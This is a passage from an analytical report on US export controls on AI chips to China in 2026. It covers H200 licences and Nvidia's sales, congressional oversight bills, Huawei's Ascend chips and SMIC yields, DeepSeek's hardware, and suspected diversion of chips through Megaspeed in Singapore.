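The first licence, issued in February 2026, covered small amounts of H200s for specific Chinese customers. Nvidia told investors that it had not yet earned anything from the programme and did not know whether China would allow any imports.

Approvals then grew much faster than deliveries. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But on 14 July he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", AsiaOne reported in *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

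China's limits on H200 imports were tighter than the US limits on exports. In August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the Chinese government let the first H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent, judging imports case by case. Each company was understood to have US approval for up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required them to keep most of these outside the mainland.

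The two governments' conditions were hard to meet together. BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies that want chips for sites in other countries, so Washington was willing to license H200s mainly for use in China, where Beijing did not want them. Hong Kong is a possible way around this, because the EAR treat it as part of China. A company that met both governments' conditions would still have found few places to install its full allowance.

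Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing has refused because it would rather build demand for China's own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

On 19 November, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licence records that BIS normally keeps confidential. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals came within six months. The total includes both Nvidia and AMD chips.

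Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reported that BIS had authorised 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, as are two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD. The department added some buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences. BIS's rule uses the EAR's definition of a military end user, not the Pentagon's list, so the approvals don't show that BIS broke it. But the two departments reached different judgments about the same companies, and a risk model that treats "military user" as a settled category won't capture this difference.

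### Nvidia's sales and plans

Sales finally appeared in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the chip family that includes the H200 and H20. She added on the same call that the shipments had stopped, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

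In August, Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for that quarter on the assumption that China would buy no data-centre processors. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) noted that the next forecast, $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, makes the same assumption. The August assumption reflected uncertainty about Beijing, but by November Nvidia had itself decided to stop the sales.

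Nvidia seems to have had more than one reason for that decision. Technopolis News read it as a sign that the company no longer wanted to test Washington's patience, and on the same day Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security policy and export controls. But Beijing had already been turning away most deliveries, so Nvidia was giving up sales it could not count on. The January rule still stands, so AMD can still apply under it and Nvidia could apply again.

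The loss has not changed Nvidia's product plans. The H200 was an existing chip that needed no redesign for China. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia's next products are Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028, and that the company raised its growth forecast for the following fiscal year from 70 to about 75 per cent. Its supply commitments, the orders it has promised to suppliers, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion. Nvidia committed that much while forecasting no orders from China, which suggests it does not expect to need them.

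### How much computing power the sales added

The licence records and the sales figure allow a rough estimate, in H100 equivalents of arithmetic speed. It counts one H200 as one H100 and one H20 as 0.15 of an H100. It assumes prices of $27,000 for an H200 and $13,000 for an H20.

| Stage | Chips | H100 equivalents if all were H200s | If all were H20s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 3.4 million | 3.4 million | 510,000 |
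| Approved | 879,868 | 880,000 | 130,000 |
| Sold by Nvidia, August to October 2026 | 89,000 H200s or 185,000 H20s | 89,000 | 28,000 |

The figures depend heavily on the mix of chip models, and the true ones are probably closer to the H200 column, since BIS had just allowed sales of that chip. If so, Nvidia delivered about a tenth of what BIS had approved for Nvidia and AMD together. The 89,000 H200s have about the same total memory bandwidth as 127,000 H100s.

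Adding all the approved chips to China's total would have overstated the increase roughly tenfold. The delivered chips are few compared with what American companies own, but even a number too small to change the balance between two countries much can undo most of the delay that a control imposes on one actor. In the earlier example, the company that wanted a model for attacking power grids needed a million chip-days, which would take 500 days with the 2,000 chips that a control left it. If it obtained a tenth of the H200s that Nvidia sold in one quarter, it could finish in about 112 days.

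### Dependence or denial

Nvidia has argued for selling chips to China since before the H200 decision. On an August 2025 earnings call, reproduced by AlphaStreet, the company said it wanted to win the support of every developer, and that "America's AI technology stack can be the world's standard". It added that every licensed sale would benefit the US economy and US leadership. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

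The argument for selling is that if Chinese companies keep buying from Nvidia, their engineers will keep writing software for its chips, and moving that software to another maker's chips takes months of work. Chinese chipmakers would then have fewer customers to learn from, and the United States would keep its influence as a supplier. The revenue would also pay for research into the next generation of chips.

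Mast put the opposing case at a hearing on 14 January, the day before the rule took effect. He argued that because AI helps to improve AI, "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing*, 2026). On this view, a chip sold today gives China an advantage that compounds. The expert witnesses did not think China was about to overtake the United States, but they too warned that wider access to American chips could greatly strengthen China's AI and its military (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*, 2026). In April, after a classified briefing, Mast and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, Rick Crawford, said that export controls had strengthened America's advantage (House Intelligence Committee, 2026), though outsiders cannot check the evidence behind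 that claim.

Much of the dispute depends on what a Chinese company would have done without the H200. If it would have bought a Chinese chip, the sale takes a customer from a Chinese chipmaker, as the dependence argument assumes, and adds only the difference in speed between the two chips. But if Chinese factories cannot make enough chips to meet demand, they will sell all of them whatever Nvidia does, so each H200 adds its full computing power to China's total and takes no sale from a Chinese chipmaker.

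Beijing's conduct fits the second case better, at least for 2026. It admitted H200s in limited numbers to companies that wanted them and kept most of the rest out of the mainland. A government that can ration imports this way can use foreign chips to fill a shortage while protecting demand for domestic ones. The dependence argument is weaker when the buyer's government understands it and acts accordingly.

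Chinese buyers have their own reason for caution, because the H20 ban would have shown any company that had planned around American chips that the US government can stop the supply with a letter. The influence that the United States gains from this dependence is also slow to take effect. Buyers get the computing power immediately, and H200s already in a data centre keep running after a cut-off. Buyers lose only replacements and support, which they feel over the years as the chips wear out or become obsolete.

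China's dependence on American software also does not seem to require licensed sales. Technopolis News reported that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Grace Blackwell chips, which BIS does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. If so, Chinese developers kept writing software for Nvidia's hardware through years of export restrictions. Their attachment to American software is real, but it lasted without the H200, so it gives only limited support to the case for selling the chip.

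The claim about research funding is easier to test. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter, and the licensed sales to China were about 2 per cent of it. The company returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter, nearly twelve times its revenue from those sales, and could have paid for any additional research out of that money. The argument would be stronger for a smaller chipmaker, or for Nvidia in a year when demand elsewhere had collapsed.

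The H200 sales did not adequately test either side's predictions. Nvidia sold too few chips to show whether large sales would slow China's chip industry, and the chips that did arrive came too recently for their effect on Chinese models to be visible. The sales do count against any forecast, hopeful or alarmed, that uses American approvals to estimate how much China will buy.

### Two bills in Congress

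Members of Congress tried to write their own limits into law. In 2025, Senator Jim Banks championed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act. Before exporting advanced chips to a country under a US arms embargo, a chipmaker would have had to certify that it had offered them to US customers first and had no US orders waiting. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Nvidia lobbied against it, and negotiators left it out of the final text that December.

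BIS adopted a similar idea weeks later, requiring H200 exporters to certify that American orders would not suffer. But the rule gives American customers no right of first refusal, and BIS can drop the condition at any time. Both measures address scarcity more than danger. Once American buyers have all the chips they want, a priority rule no longer restrains sales to China, though the chips are still just as useful to a hostile actor.

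Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 19 December 2025, shortly after the President's announcement, to give Congress oversight of the licences. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the bill would require the government to notify Congress of sales to adversaries of any processor at least as capable as the H20, and compared the procedure to the one for arms sales. Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026) explained that the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee would have 30 days to review a licence and possibly block it. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill.

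The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026, with one member voting present. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reported that the bill by then also contained a two-year ban on selling Blackwell chips to China. BIS already presumes denial of export licences for those chips, so the ban would mainly stop a President from allowing their sale, as Trump had done with the H200.

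The committee's vote moved the bill towards the full House. Ten months later, Mast published the licence records using a power he already had under the 2018 Act. By then, BIS had approved the sales. Under his bill, the two committees would have seen the licences for Tencent and Alibaba while they could still object.

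## Huawei and DeepSeek: Chinese plans for chips and models under the controls

Chinese companies that cannot import H200s mostly turn to Huawei, a Shenzhen telecommunications company that designs the Ascend line of AI chips. Huawei has a larger share of the Chinese AI chip market than any other domestic designer. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List, its main export blacklist, in May 2019. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Ascend chips anywhere could break US export controls, because they were probably made with American technology. Chinese companies kept buying the chips. One customer is DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that built its early models on Nvidia's chips and now runs much of its service on Huawei's.

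### Huawei's roadmap

Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, presented the company's plans in a September 2025 speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025). A year later his successor, David Wang, moved some of the dates forward, as AsiaOne reported in *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

| Ascend chip | Date in the 2025 plan | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
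| 950PR | early 2026 | in mass production since early 2026 |
| 950DT | late 2026 | in use at DeepSeek |
| 960DT | late 2027 | due early 2027 |
| 960PR | late 2027 | due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| 970 | late 2028 | due 2028 |
| 980 | none given | due 2029 |

The two versions of the 950 have the same processor but different memory. The 950PR reads its memory at 1,600 GB/s and suits the first stage of answering a user, when the model processes the prompt. The 950DT reads at 4,000 GB/s and suits the second stage, when the model generates its answer.

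Both versions perform about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That gives a TPP of 8,000, half the H100's and more than three times the H20's. The older Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,000, and Huawei was already selling it when Nvidia's H20 revenue collapsed in late 2025. Chinese buyers could therefore get a domestic chip with five times the H20's arithmetic speed, which makes the collapse less surprising.

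newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026) gives specifications for Huawei's next large system that imply a TPP of about 15,600 for each Ascend 960, just below the 15,832 of the H200, which BIS is now willing to license. If Huawei keeps to its schedule, in 2027 it will match the arithmetic speed of a chip generation that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia will be further ahead by then, and the research group Epoch AI expects Huawei to trail by three to four years in chip performance until at least 2030.

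### Many weak chips in one machine

Huawei makes up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, and Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* counts 6,912 optical modules in the links. Nvidia's comparable system connects 72 chips in a single rack with short copper cables.

Huawei's CloudMatrix system is about 1.6 times as fast as Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack but draws more than four times the power. One CloudMatrix system has the arithmetic speed of about 290 H100s, compared with about 180 for the Blackwell rack. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that 42 CloudMatrix systems would draw about 23 megawatts, or some 550 kilowatts each. The Blackwell rack draws roughly 130 kilowatts.

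Newer parts reduce this penalty. Huawei says new optical components will save 550 kilowatts in its 4,096-chip Atlas 960E, or 134 watts per chip. In Cunningham's engineering model, a 950DT uses about as much energy per word of output as Nvidia's GB300, and a third as much as the 910C. Nobody has published measurements to confirm this.

Larger systems are also harder to use efficiently. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can send data to any other at full speed. Huawei cannot do this across thousands of chips, so its largest design groups them in layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system of 8,192 chips. Data moving between pods may have to wait for shared links, so engineers have to divide the work so that chips exchange data mostly with nearby chips. Huawei doesn't publish the figures that would show how well this works.

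By September 2026 Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 of these linked systems, which it calls supernodes, to over 370 customers. Chinese reports disagree about which chip the systems used. *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026) describes them as 910C systems, while *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布* (董, 2026) describes them as systems of the newer 950. The 950 machine that Huawei exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the full size it had announced.

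### SMIC's process and its yields

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading foundry, makes most of the processors for the 950. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects both foundries to improve and TSMC's density to stay about twice SMIC's.

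A foundry also loses dies to defects, and large dies suffer most. If defects fall at random on the wafer, then

share of working dies = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

SMIC does not publish its yields. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, which implies about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. At that defect rate, the share of working dies would fall to 35 per cent at 400 square millimetres, 18 per cent at 665 and 12 per cent at 800.

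These numbers help to explain why Huawei's 2026 flagship, the 950, has less raw arithmetic speed than its 2025 flagship, the 910C. Huawei gave up performance so that it could make the chip in quantity. The 910C contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them reportedly from TSMC. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, and its two dies are about 400 square millimetres each. At the illustrative defect rate, the smaller size gives more than three times as many working dies per wafer.

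TSMC's part in the 910C was a failure of the controls. Epoch AI writes that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through the chip designer Sophgo, which has denied doing business with Huawei. The foundry presumption that BIS issued in January 2025 makes such purchases harder.

### Chipmaking tools and the allies

SMIC is stuck near this density because it cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which the finest patterns require. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. SMIC instead uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and exposes the same layer several times, which takes longer and creates more chances for error. Epoch AI expects no Chinese substitute for ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines until after 2030.

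The United States needed Japan and the Netherlands to impose this limit. In October 2022 it restricted sales of American tools and barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories. Japan followed in July 2023 with licence requirements for 23 types of equipment, and the Netherlands in September 2023 with requirements for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines. Neither ally barred its own people from supporting the factories, as the US had. In the nine months or more between the US and allied rules, Chinese factories could stock up on Dutch and Japanese equipment. When BIS extended its foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made tools in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands.

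The differences between American and allied controls matter for Huawei's next step, which is to stack one layer of processor circuits on top of another. Huawei calls this LogicFolding and plans to use it in Ascend chips from 2030. According to Epoch AI, a Chinese factory needs a licence to buy tools for etching the vertical channels between layers if the seller is the American company Lam Research, but not if it is Japan's Tokyo Electron. Epoch AI also found that the machines that bond the layers are uncontrolled, whether they come from Besi in the Netherlands, EV Group in Austria or Applied Materials in California.

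Chinese factories appear to be using it. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. Besi's figures don't identify the buyers, and memory makers use the same machines.

### High-bandwidth memory

For now, memory limits Huawei's output more than processors do. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the US memory rule of December 2024. CXMT, China's main producer, was only starting production. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output from how many chips each source of memory could supply. The last column below divides Epoch's total, counting each 950 as half an H100, as Epoch does.

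| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | slower Chinese-made type | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | foreign, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

By this estimate, foreign memory went into 43 per cent of the computing power that Huawei produced in 2026. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative because they come from unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue. It is more confident that the stockpile runs out during the year.

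Huawei uses the 950PR to work around the memory shortage. The chip processes prompts with ordinary memory, which leaves the scarce memory for chips that generate answers. The export controls have therefore changed which chips Huawei makes as well as how many.

### How much Huawei can make

The same estimate puts Nvidia's 2026 output at 5.9 million chips, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, is less than 4 per cent of that computing power, or about 6 per cent at the top of the uncertainty range. In 2025 Huawei made about 800,000 chips and Nvidia sold 4.5 million. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, kept the estimate of a 25-fold gap after Huawei moved its dates forward.

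For later years, Epoch AI counts only the chips that Huawei could build with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. By this measure, Huawei's output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028, when Huawei would make the equivalent of about a million H100s. This leaves out the 950PR and similar chips. With those included, Chinese memory was already enough for Huawei to match about 2 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2026, so 1 per cent is better read as a minimum. Even in an optimistic case where China makes 18 times as much of this memory by the end of 2030, Huawei would make only 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents that year, less than a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028.

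Huawei is one of several suppliers. Cunningham estimates 2025 shipments from Cambricon, another Chinese designer, at 142,000 chips. But the other suppliers compete with Huawei for the same memory, so their growth partly reduces Huawei's.

In September 2026, Huawei put off selling its AI chips worldwide because Chinese customers wanted more than it could supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

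### Horinger and Colossus 2

Production estimates depend on information about supply chains that companies keep secret. Epoch AI also uses a second method, looking at data centres from above. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia and concluded that it has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

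The analysis began with satellite photographs. AI servers give off a lot of heat, so the number and size of the cooling units on a roof indicate how much power the building can use. The analysis excluded one zone of the campus because it had few cooling units. The remaining four buildings had room for a total of 286 megawatts of computing equipment. The signs that a building was running were water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured smears in the images, which moving fan blades leave. Three buildings, with a combined capacity of 170 megawatts, appeared to be running.

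Cottier and Bye estimated which chips were inside by taking Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales and assuming four months from sale to installation. They arrived at 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90 per cent confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000).

The ratio has since fallen because the American site is growing. In late November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* raised its estimate for that site to 1,475,000 H100 equivalents, which would put Horinger at 5.5 per cent of the American total. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028.

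The Horinger site is a poor guide to China's total computing capacity because it holds under a tenth of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match it. China's chips are spread out, which hampers a very large training run but hardly affects an operator who wants to run many copies of a finished model.

China lags the United States far less in data-centre buildings and power than in chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, which puts China at more than two-fifths of the American total.

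### What DeepSeek trained on

DeepSeek trained V3, the model that made it widely known at the end of 2024, on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down for China. It then tried to train a successor, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei's programming software, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature than CUDA, the Nvidia equivalent that most AI engineers have learned. SemiAnalysis reports that the attempt delayed DeepSeek's next model and that most of DeepSeek's service still ran on Western chips at the time.

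DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. According to Quartz (2026), Huawei said its chips had played a role in the training, but nobody outside the companies knows how large. Training starts with pre-training, the most expensive stage, in which the model learns from trillions of words. Much of the later work, including most of reinforcement learning, is inference, which suits Huawei's Ascend chips far better than pre-training does.

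According to a July leak, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equivalent to 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Cunningham checked this four-to-one ratio against an engineering model and found it reasonable for running models, where one Nvidia GB300 does the work of about three of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs. For training the largest models, one GB300 does the work of eight to ten. He concluded that 16,000 chips could handle DeepSeek's traffic and much of its later-stage training, but that there is no evidence V4 was pre-trained on them.

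Meituan, a Chinese company that runs a food-delivery service, says it trained a model with 1.6 trillion weights, LongCat 2.0, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham found the account technically plausible. LongCat performs well below the leading models, and Meituan has not disclosed how long the run took or how many chips failed during it. Even so, Meituan's account makes R2's failure look like a problem of software and experience that Chinese engineers can solve.

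On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the system already handles substantial live traffic. Over a two-hour period it typically began to answer after 277 milliseconds and wrote 138 tokens per second for each user. DeepSeek chose the period and did not disclose what share of its traffic runs on Ascend chips. The same code supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek has not committed itself to Huawei's chips alone.

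### What DeepSeek's methods saved

V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. At two operations per weight, a token takes about 98 billion operations. If the model used all its weights, a token would take 3.2 trillion operations, nearly 33 times as many.

The method reduces arithmetic but not storage, because every weight must still be held in memory. Stored as 8-bit numbers, V4-Pro's weights take up 1,600 gigabytes, so they alone need the memory of at least twelve 950DTs. Such a design suits Huawei, whose chips are weak at arithmetic and come in large linked groups.

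With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek's V4-Pro also needs about a quarter of the computation per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed, and a tenth of the memory to store the conversation, according to DeepSeek figures in Aesop Academy (2026). The memory savings let each chip serve more users.

A third saving comes from storing the results of text the model has already processed, since software agents resend a long history with every request. In the December figures that 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports, the average request was 98,440 tokens long and DeepSeek already had 97.2 per cent of it stored, leaving about 2,760 tokens to process. Each chip processes 26,030 new tokens per second. DeepSeek also published a speed of 929,600 tokens per second, which includes the stored tokens and is the lower figure divided by the 2.8 per cent that are new. Users who send fresh documents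 every time would get the lower speed.

Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, while OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic $25. DeepSeek expected to cut the price further once Huawei made more Ascend 950 chips, so a chip shortage was still keeping the price up.

Since DeepSeek publishes its methods, American companies can use them too, and the ratio between the two countries' capacity stays about the same. A risk model still has to account for these savings, because an actor with a fixed goal, such as the company in the power-grid example, needs fewer chips whatever its rivals do. If it buys Ascend chips, it also isn't subject to the testing and customer screening that BIS requires for an H200 licence.

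### Beijing's purchasing rules

Huawei's sales also depend on the Chinese government, which has made foreign chips harder to buy. In September 2025 China's internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. That November, Reuters reported that new data centres with any state funding could use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on the others case by case. Beijing's limits on the H200 followed in 2026.

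The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that local governments, including Inner Mongolia's, were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. These subsidies help offset the cost of electricity, the main running expense of Huawei's approach.

Beijing issued these measures as guidance to companies and did not publish most of them, so their reach is uncertain. Private companies kept some freedom. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reports that the developer Z.ai has filled a very large site entirely with Chinese chips, but Z.ai is on a US blacklist and had little choice. Developers that can still get Nvidia chips tend to use them for their most important training runs.

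### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Many people in China say the controls sped up the country's push for self-sufficiency. *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), on a Chinese government website, makes this claim. According to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, Xu said in 2025 that the controls had forced Huawei to build its own supply chain. This account benefits both Huawei and Beijing, but it has a plausible mechanism. Engineers who can't get Nvidia chips report faults in Huawei's software and help to fix them, as happened with DeepSeek's December release. Investors and customers respond as well. CXMT's shares rose nearly 500 per cent on their first day of trading in July 2026, and ByteDance signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the company.

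Others think the controls are the main thing holding China back. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave its output below half of Nvidia's. It also warns that selling China three million H200 chips would provide more computing power than Chinese factories could until 2028 or 2029.

The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because there are two kinds of controls. Banning Nvidia's chips sends customers to Huawei by removing its strongest competitor, while banning lithography machines and memory limits how many of those customers Huawei can supply. As long as Huawei sells everything it makes, extra customers can only give it and its suppliers a reason to build more factories for future production.

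China was trying to build its own chip industry before 2022, which weakens the claim that the controls created the effort. It set up a national chip fund in 2014, and a year later its "Made in China 2025" plan set targets for domestic production. Huawei announced the first Ascend chips in 2018, before the United States blacklisted it. SMIC was shipping chips from a 7-nanometre process by 2021, more than a year before the October 2022 rules. The United States had blacklisted both companies by then, so SMIC's chips may have been a response to earlier controls, but the fund and the first Ascend chips came too early to be one.

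Chinese companies have progressed fastest in linking chips, in software and in model design, which the controls barely touch. In lithography, where the controls are tightest, SMIC remains at half of TSMC's density. This pattern is a better test of whether being cut off spurs progress, because a strong enough spur should have produced the largest gains under the tightest controls. The evidence from memory is mixed, since CXMT is expanding fast but Huawei still relied on foreign memory stacks for a large part of its output two years after the US rule.

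In 2026, Beijing's import policy was the binding limit on China's supply of finished chips at the H200's level of performance. If nearly all the American chips that BIS approved for China that year were H200s, they had as much computing power as all the chips Huawei made that year, and importing them could have roughly doubled China's new supply. Beijing turned most of them away. For tools and memory, the binding limit was foreign controls, since Chinese factories bought what they could and smugglers brought in more.

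## Megaspeed and the diversion of chips through other countries

Some American chips in China arrived without a licence because a buyer in a third country imported them lawfully and then passed them on. Moving a legally exported item to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have it is called diversion. The best-known suspected case concerns Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out computing power. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024. On 8 December 2026, federal prosecutors in New York alleged that three men had diverted servers to China for Megaspeed and its customers, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Megaspeed is not one of the defendants, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

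### Why diverted chips are hard to find

Suppose a dealer delivers 1,000 advanced chips to a data centre in Malaysia. If the buyer is a subsidiary of a German company and uses the chips in Malaysia, the sale is lawful. If the parent company is in Beijing, the exporter needs a licence. Until BIS's November 2026 rule, the owner could also keep the chips in Malaysia and rent them to a Beijing company over a network without a licence. Diversion begins when the owner or a later buyer sends the chips on to China. On the day of delivery, all of these cases look the same to the dealer.

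BIS has few people to check on chips after they are exported. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted in 2025 that a single BIS export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia. Congress gave BIS about $191 million for all its licensing and enforcement in fiscal year 2025, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the largest smuggling case of 2026.

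Resale makes enforcement harder. Nvidia mostly sells chips to server makers, who sell to dealers and data-centre companies, who have customers of their own. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators in December 2026 that leakage probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Each resale adds a company that BIS has to identify, often in a country where American investigators need the local police to give them access.

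Inspectors also struggle to count servers once a data centre has installed them. A large site may hold thousands, and opening a running machine interrupts a customer's work. Inspectors therefore check a sample, and their chance of catching a problem is roughly

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − m × r)^n

where m is the share of servers missing, r is the chance of recognising that a given server is missing or fake, and n is the number checked. If 5 per cent are missing and an inspector checks 20 at random, the chance is 64 per cent, provided every gap is obvious. If the operator has filled the gaps with replicas and the inspector recognises only one in ten, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, and the inspector would have to check about 200 servers to restore it. Prosecutors say this happened. In the New York case they allege that the conspirators used dummy servers to pass US inspections after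 the real ones had gone to China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed split from a Chinese computer-game company and was called 7Road International until March 2023. Its total assets grew about 90-fold between late 2023 and 2024, to almost $3 billion, according to Singapore corporate records cited in MPR News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). Its revenue rose from nothing to more than $294 million.

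These financial accounts are consistent with either explanation of the company's business. If all the assets were servers at $40,000 per chip, Megaspeed owned about 75,000 chips. Renting them out all year at $2 an hour each would have earned $1.3 billion, more than four times the reported revenue. The shortfall would make sense if chips arrived late in the year or if they had been moved elsewhere.

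The table gives the main dates. Most of the official dates come from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, which the Department of Justice (2026) published on 17 November. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) separates the official dates from claims that The New York Times attributed to unnamed officials.

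| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation | official statement |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | official statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; BIS agents and Singapore police inspect the company and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang | official statement |
| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel emails the investigators about the case | unnamed official |
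| Later in 2025 | Commerce pauses its work at the Justice Department's request | unnamed sources |
| 12 November 2026 | Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's chief executive | company announcement |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List; Nvidia's board reinstates Huang | official rule; company announcement |
| 8 December 2026 | Prosecutors name Megaspeed in the New York case | indictment |

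The two departments did not say what the June 2025 inspection found. Fortune reported that Jensen Huang later told senators Nvidia had cut off Megaspeed for refusing to open some boxes. Such a refusal is a warning sign, and a careful supplier would stop selling, but it does not show where any chip went.

### The disputed transfer to the Justice Department

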